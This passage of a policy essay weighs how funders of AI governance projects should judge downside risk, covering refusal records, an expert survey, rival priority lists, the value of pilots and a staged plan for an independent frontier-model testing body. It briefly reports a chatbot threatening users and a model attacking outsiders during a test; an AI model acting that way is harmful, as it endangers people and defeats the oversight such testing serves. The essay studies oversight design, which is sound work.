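A funder may turn down a goal because of possible harm without judging it harmful. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that doubt about whether a goal would help or harm was often enough for it not to prioritize that goal. The example grant misses a bar of 25 units but would still do good in expectation, and another funder with a bar of 15 that agrees with the estimate should fund it.

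The next funder therefore needs to know whether the earlier one thought the project would leave the world worse off, and why. This can be hard to find out. The reason may be confidential, for example if a former colleague accused the applicant of faking data. A written criticism may reach the applicant, and applicants who expect their refusals to circulate may stop applying. An open database of refusals could also make funders more likely to make the same mistakes, because one hasty judgement would influence everyone who read it.

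A contributor to *discussion about ai safety funding fb transcript* proposes a more limited system, in which a trusted third party records refused proposals. A funder considering one of them could ask the third party for an introduction to whoever refused it, so sensitive details wouldn't circulate widely. The system wouldn't stop a donor who never asks, and the contributor worries most about entrepreneurs who are used to taking large risks and might give without considering possible harm.

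When a funder thinks a project might do net harm, it could also tell the applicant and offer a conversation with a specialist about safer versions, as a participant in *issues with centralised grantmaking* suggests. An applicant who receives only a polite refusal may reasonably conclude that the funder was short of money and apply elsewhere. An explanation gives a well-meaning applicant a chance to change or drop the plan, although it takes staff time and will sometimes start an argument.

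Some people would go further and leave the decisions to a few large funders. Fewer funders means fewer chances for an extreme optimist to act alone, but one funder's blind spot can then end a good project. Another participant in the same discussion suggests a compromise in which a central team screens out clearly harmful projects and many funders choose freely among the rest. This seems better than giving a few funders control over everything, because the curse is a reason to prevent harmful projects, not merely unpromising ones. The five-funder example supports having several people with different backgrounds do the screening and record their judgements separately. It also supports a rule that one objection is enough to start a closer look but not to reject the project.

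## Which risky goals should a community start on, and how?

Funders who have agreed how to screen out harmful projects still have to choose what to work on first. They could begin by asking experts in the field. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 (47%) responded.

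### What informed people would fund

Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and they could suggest others. They also described the main plan they would propose for getting safely through the development of transformative AI, and estimated the risk of existential catastrophe and the date when transformative AI would arrive. Answers like these can help explain why people disagree about a goal. For example, someone who expects transformative AI in five years has little use for a programme that takes twenty years.

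The public posts describe the questions but don't list the answers. For *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) put a summary in an online folder and expected readers to follow a sharing policy. At first people had to request access. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed, but the policy still applied.

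Even the full results would have limits. Rethink Priorities looked for people who knew one approach to AI governance, so the answers can't show what chip engineers, trade officials or sceptics of AI risk would think. More than half of the people it invited didn't reply. The survey also came before ChatGPT, and one author later warned that readers might notice odd omissions because events since then had opened new opportunities for policy. He still thought the list worked as an overview for people who already knew the basics.

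Another objection is that a survey is the wrong way to find good goals. It comes from a comment on *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (johnswentworth, 2023), a post which complains that few people in the field work on its bottlenecks. The commenter argued that people should start from the outcome they want, such as surviving AI, and work backward to what would have to happen first. They should then look hard for flaws in each idea and gather information about the available options. On this view, a survey is mainly useful for letting everyone know what everyone else thinks.

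Reasoning back from a catastrophe can turn up goals that nobody had listed, but it relies on an account of how the catastrophe would happen, and specialists disagree about that too. Muehlhauser said in 2021 that a fair amount of private work on which goals to pursue had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. A survey can show who rejects an argument so that someone can ask them why, though it can't repair a bad argument.

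That second step is essential for judging downside risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 87 of the 107 respondents liked a goal and 20 expected it to do serious harm. The average would look good, but those 20 might be the only people who had noticed how the goal could backfire. A question about funding also combines several judgements, since respondents may be unenthusiastic because they think a goal is harmful, is hopeless or already has enough money. Wide support is a good reason to investigate a goal early, but to learn whether the goal is safe, a funder would have to ask separately how likely it is to make things worse, and how.

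### Rankings that list the drawbacks

Later reviews cover drawbacks more fully. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher commissioned by Rethink Priorities, spent three months looking for neglected projects in AI safety. For each idea, he explains how it is supposed to work, names organisations already doing it and gives some pros and cons. He concentrates on advocacy about extinction risk and on making AI go well for animals, mainly because he thinks both get too little money and effort. His top four ideas are talking to policymakers about extinction risk, drafting legislation, persuading companies to train models to consider animals, and planning for animal welfare after transformative AI arrives.

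Dickens takes the possibility of harm seriously, but it has little effect on his conclusions. He calls backfire "a risk you have to take" at some point, because nobody can get a policy passed without advocating for it. In earlier research he found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, although many people expect the opposite, and he infers that milder advocacy probably doesn't backfire either. He admits that he has no direct evidence for this inference. It is a fairly large one, since a protest aims to win over the public, whereas an AI bill also has to survive well-funded opponents.

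He is more cautious where a mistake would be permanent. He doesn't recommend advocacy in China, partly because the government may blacklist an organisation, and that damage is nearly irreversible. He also wouldn't recommend mailing books on AI risk to powerful people until someone had investigated what could go wrong.

Todd instead looks for measures that would help, or at least do little harm, according to many different views of AI, then ranks them by how neglected they are relative to their potential, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. The second of his 11 priorities includes testing by independent organisations, and the last is to improve the list. He gives fewer drawbacks for each goal than Dickens does, but he warns that every goal "could easily make things worse" and that anyone confident of helping is wrong.

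Todd's method favours preparation, because people who disagree about whether to slow AI down can still agree to work out how a slowdown would operate. This is useful, but it may hide part of their disagreement, because governments are more likely to halt AI development once they have a tested way to do it. Some supporters of preparation want to make a halt more likely, while others see that as a danger.

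Informed people disagree widely about whether to give governments more expertise in AI. Todd considers technically trained people in government an especially pressing need. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call recruiting such people the most important part of preparing a government to regulate AI. Dickens thinks a general effort to increase expertise would do more harm than good. He argues that "experts" often means current or former employees of AI companies, who may weaken regulation, and that telling officials how important AI is has encouraged them to race against China.

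The two sides could test some of this by checking who governments hire and what those people then recommend. Britain's AISI would be a good place to start, because Winter and Bullock report that recruiting researchers from frontier companies is one of its formal performance measures. AISI has since published unflattering findings about Anthropic's models, so former employees evidently don't always protect the industry. But Dickens's worry about racing concerns what ministers do with the advice, and a report on one model is weak evidence about that.

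### Research, preparation or early action

In 2021 Muehlhauser advised people who cared about AI risk to choose jobs partly for the knowledge and credibility they would gain, so that they could help during an "AI crunch time", the years when people make the most important decisions. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He encouraged some people to research which goals were worth pursuing, but cautioned that he and several others had tried for years and it wasn't clear that they had learned much.

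A commenter who had helped governments plan for the long term found this surprising. The commenter saw almost no public sign of the usual first steps, such as listing plausible goals, mapping possible futures or running tabletop exercises. Several research organisations had also told the commenter that nobody was doing this work. In the commenter's experience, good goals had seemed fairly easy to find. One example was equipping influential officials to decide well when the time comes, which could start with clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy software.

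Muehlhauser replied that specialists disagreed even about whether to make governments smarter on AI, although some objected only that it wouldn't matter much. The later dispute between Dickens and the others supports his point. But the commenter was right that basic steps were missing, and the list of 53 goals supplied one of them a year later.

More research is still worthwhile, but Muehlhauser's advice to build credibility over many years is less useful now, because the earliest date in his range has already passed. Someone who begins a ten-year career plan today may finish it after the most important decisions have been made.

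#### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and put great effort into becoming able to regulate well. They start from four assumptions:

- Transformative AI could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

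Their measures include confidential reports from developers to the government, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluations, better security and much more hiring. Most would put little burden on companies. They estimate that under a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

Winter and Bullock prefer rules that officials can change without new legislation. California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have had to pass a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed a regulation much faster. Winter and Bullock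 also suggest conditional rules, which take effect only after a specified event.

Dickens worries less about getting a law wrong, because legislators can amend it. For example, the first American environmental protections were weak and later ones were stronger. After a brief look at historical cases, he thinks weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than not. Winter and Bullock think regulation is harder to change than people expect, and note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

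Both may be right. Legislators may well strengthen a weak law after passing it, yet almost never repeal it. A good law that doesn't go far enough could then be improved, but a law that makes catastrophe more likely could also be strengthened, and would probably stay in force. For a mixed-sign goal, it therefore matters more that laws are hard to repeal than that they are easy to amend.

The weakest part of Winter and Bullock's case is their treatment of cost. They argue that with so much at stake, governments should pay for a measure even if there is a 95% chance that it achieves nothing. This argument works only if the other 5% is nearly all benefit. They restrict it to measures that seem likely to help on balance, but for many AI goals, people disagree about whether that condition is met.

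They answer two objections about power more carefully. They respond to the worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them by saying that elected politicians must supervise those officials, and that gathering information is much less open to abuse than forbidding things. They also leave broader emergency powers off their list. They think the American government's dispute with Anthropic over a military contract shows how officials can turn such powers against a domestic company.

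#### Acting before the evidence is in

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for strong evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers also commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could help someone sue.

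Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process regulation goals, including registration of frontier models, incident reports and risk assessments by independent organisations. By their count in February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments, although China, the European Union and South Korea had partial requirements.

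They are closer to the people they criticise, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, than the title suggests. That group had asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. A duty to file a report commits a government to very little, so someone could hold both positions.

Casper and colleagues are a little too confident that process rules are safe. In response to the fear of a slippery slope, they argue that if reports lead to stricter laws, it will be because legislators found the information persuasive. But accurate information can also persuade people to do something dangerous. If a report shows that a model is excellent at breaking into computers, one government may restrict the model and another may build its own.

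Dickens argues most bluntly for acting now. He sees a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI within five years and thinks most current safety work would take decades to produce results. He cites an estimate that the field has three times as many governance researchers as advocates, and argues that by the time the researchers agree on what to do, it will probably be too late. By contrast, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, credits most of the concrete progress, such as the network of AI safety institutes and the export controls on chips, to dozens of people who worked mostly behind the scenes for years. Dickens's favourite projects, drafting bills and briefing officials, are also mostly quiet work, so the two men disagree more about publicity than about whether to act.

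A community can combine learning, preparing and acting. Outside tests and confidential reports are good candidates for early work because they do some of each. They supply facts to researchers, teach officials how to oversee companies and change how those companies behave now. They can still do harm, so it is worth asking whether a small trial could reveal the harm in time.

### What a pilot is worth

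The example grant from Open Philanthropy's 2020 account is worth 20 units, which is 40 units of expected benefit minus 20 of expected harm. Suppose a pilot costs 5 units and catches 75% of the harmful cases early enough to stop them. The chance of harm falls from 20% to 5%, and the grant is worth

40 − 5 − 5 = 30 units

This passes the illustrative bar of 25. The gain disappears if the pilot also gives false alarms or takes too long:

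| Version of the grant | Calculation | Value in units |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 40 − 20 | 20 |
| Pilot catches 75% of harmful cases | 40 − 5 − 5 | 30 |
| Pilot also wrongly stops a quarter of the good cases | 30 − 5 − 5 | 20 |
| Pilot catches 75% of harmful cases, but the delay reduces the benefit by a quarter | 30 − 5 − 5 | 20 |
| Pilot itself does the irreversible harm | 40 − 20 − 5 | 15 |

More generally, if the pilot catches a share c of the harmful cases and wrongly stops a share f of the good ones, the grant is worth

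40 × (1 − f) − 20 × (1 − c) − 5 units

A pilot with no false alarms therefore has to catch more than a quarter of the harmful cases to be worth its cost, and at least half of them to bring the grant up to the bar. For every 10% of good cases that the pilot wrongly stops, it has to catch another 20% of the harmful ones to make up for it, because this grant is twice as likely to help as to harm.

The last row of the table is easy to overlook. A pilot is useful only if the warning comes before the damage and someone can act on it. For example, publishing a dangerous technique for a month is no way to test whether it would help defenders more than attackers, because everyone would then have the technique and stopping the trial would achieve nothing.

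A good pilot also makes disagreement about the chance of harm matter less. If specialists' estimates range from 10% to 50%, the grant's average value ranges from 30 units down to −10 without a pilot, and from 32.5 down to 22.5 with a pilot that catches 75% of the harmful cases. With the pilot, the grant does good on average whichever specialist is right. It also meets the bar of 25 as long as the chance of harm is no more than 40%, compared with 15% without a pilot. A funder who agreed with the most worried specialists would still turn it down. The 75% is also a guess, but it depends mostly on how early the harm would show, which is often easier to judge than whether a goal is good for the world.

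Small trials are much better at finding careless work than at finding bad goals. If 15 of the 20 percentage points of harm come from careless execution, a pilot that catches exactly those 15 raises the grant's value to 30 units. If only 5 points come from carelessness, the pilot gains nothing, because it costs as much as it saves. A subsidy for one small chip factory would show whether officials can run the scheme competently, but it would give almost no evidence about whether a hundred factories would bring dangerous AI closer.

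### Questions to answer before starting

These sums suggest what a group should write down before it begins work on a mixed-sign goal:

1. How could the goal do harm, both through careless work and through success?
2. Which fact decides whether success would help or harm?
3. Who can veto the work, and is at least one of those people outside the project?
4. What result would make them stop, and by what date will they check?
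5. Which effects could nobody undo?

The staff of a pilot need to know how the project could cause harm so that they know what to look for. A funder who knows which fact determines whether the goal helps or harms can decide what to research and whether a trial could reveal that fact. The person with the veto should not depend on the project for a job or a reputation, because people who run a project will usually find reasons to continue. For the same reason, those people should agree in advance on what would make them stop. The list of permanent effects shows what the pilot has to leave out.

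The answers also help to put goals in order. A registry of chips in large data centres is a good early choice, since a government can run it for a few companies first and delete the records if it goes badly. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research is a small trial of the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. It can't show, however, how foreign developers would respond if the whole American industry had to wait. Chips with a built-in off switch should come much later, because they will stay in use for years regardless of what people learn about their effects.

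The drawback of this order is that some valuable goals have no safe small version, so a community that only starts work it can reverse will neglect them. Going ahead without a pilot can be right if the deciding fact is clear enough and the opportunity is about to close. A community should also avoid putting all its effort into goals that depend on the same assumption, because they could all fail if it is wrong.

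### Outside testing, from start to finish

Suppose several funders want to pay for a new organisation to test frontier models. Its staff would examine each model before release and before the developer relies on it heavily in its own research. They would send a full report to the government and publish a shorter one. The idea has wide support. Todd proposes a standards body that would test the latest models and publish the results, Casper and colleagues want governments to require independent assessments, and Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidise a range of independent evaluators.

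#### How it could do harm

The most obvious danger from careless work is that a model attacks outsiders during a test, as happened in the summer of 2026. The testers could also leak a dangerous technique or a company's trade secrets.

Success could also do less visible harm. A good result could reassure people about a model that is dangerous, and an impressive one could encourage rivals to catch up. Dickens raises the second problem about demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and worries more about general tests of what models can do. He is more favourable to demonstrations with a clear plan for their use, such as those the non-profit Palisade Research builds for policymakers. The new organisation could follow that example by deciding who needs each result before running the test, and by publishing weaknesses in safeguards more readily than results that show a model's skill.

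#### The fact that decides the sign

Whether testing helps probably depends most on what developers and officials do after a model passes. Suppose that, without outside tests, developers' own caution would delay three of ten dangerous models. If testers can recognise six of the ten, the tests will help even if developers stop worrying about every model that passes. But if testers can recognise only two and developers treat a pass as permission to release, only two will be delayed, one fewer than without tests. If developers stay as cautious as before and treat the tests as an extra check, at least three will be delayed.

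So the testers don't need to be excellent for the programme to do good, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. Testers can discourage that by reporting what they looked for, what they found and how long they had, and by refusing to issue certificates.

A pilot can check whether a developer responds to test results as it said it would. Before each test, the developer would write down what it would do after a bad, unclear or good result. A year later, an outsider would compare those plans with what the developer did. Some of the harm from success would then show up while the programme was still small.

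#### Who can veto, and what would stop the work

The number of people who must agree should depend on the decision. Any member of staff should be able to end a test run, because stopping by mistake wastes a few hours, while continuing by mistake could damage a stranger's systems. Two people, one of them from outside the organisation, should approve publishing anything that might help an attacker. A majority of the funders could decide whether to expand the programme, after each has separately recorded an opinion.

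As long as testing is voluntary, the developer can also block it by refusing access. The companies that most need testing may be the ones that refuse, and a company that agrees may ask for control over what the testers write. The organisation should let the company remove specified security details and trade secrets but not conclusions, and should ask an outsider to settle disputes.

The funders should agree on at least three stopping conditions. Any unexpected connection to the outside world ends the run. A second such failure halts all testing until someone independent has found the cause. If, after a year, no developer or official has changed a decision because of the tests, the funders redesign the programme or close it. This last condition could give false alarms, because companies may not admit what influenced them and a good safety record may leave little to change. A pause to investigate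 is therefore better than immediate closure. It would lose much less of the benefit than the pilot in the table, which cancels good projects.

#### What can be undone

The funders can end a contract or close the organisation, but they can't recall a published technique or restore a stranger's lost data. A law falls somewhere in between, since repeal is possible but unlikely. This suggests the following order:

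| Stage | What the testers do | What has to be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Test one developer's model offline and publish no dangerous details | The isolation holds and the developer acts on the results |
| Regular testing | Test several developers' models before release | The tests find problems that the companies missed, and nobody treats a pass as proof of safety |
| Legal right of access | Test every frontier model, with reports to the government | Officials can protect the information and understand it |
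| Legal pass mark | Advise a government that can block a model | The tests reliably recognise dangerous models |

Existing testers, such as AISI and METR, are past the stage of a simple trial, but a new organisation should show that it can contain a model before it tests the most capable ones. Winter and Bullock recommend a similar sequence for the law, with reporting duties first and audits once those are working. A legal right of access for testers would deal with companies that refuse tests. It would also help with the fear of lawsuits that Casper and colleagues describe, because a developer couldn't decline a test to avoid a damaging document.

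#### Whether to start

Nobody has measured the real figures for this programme, so we can use the example grant's instead. Most of the known damage from testing came from poor containment, so we can again assume that 15 of the 20 points of harm come from careless work. A pilot that caught all 15 points would make the grant worth 30 units, enough to fund it. If the comparison of plans with decisions also caught half of the remaining harm, the grant would be worth 32.5.

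These figures depend on keeping the trial offline. A capable model connected to the live internet could do permanent damage during the trial, and the grant could be worth as little as 15 units. The funders should accept the less realistic results of an offline trial at first, and allow a connection only after the organisation has shown that it notices trouble quickly and can cut the model off.

The trial could begin now, since it needs only a willing developer and a secure set of computers. Drafting a law on access could begin at the same time, because legislation is slow and the drafters can use the trial's results as they arrive. The pass mark should wait until the tests are much better. A government that adopted one today would find it hard to repeal, and each dangerous model that passed would have official approval.
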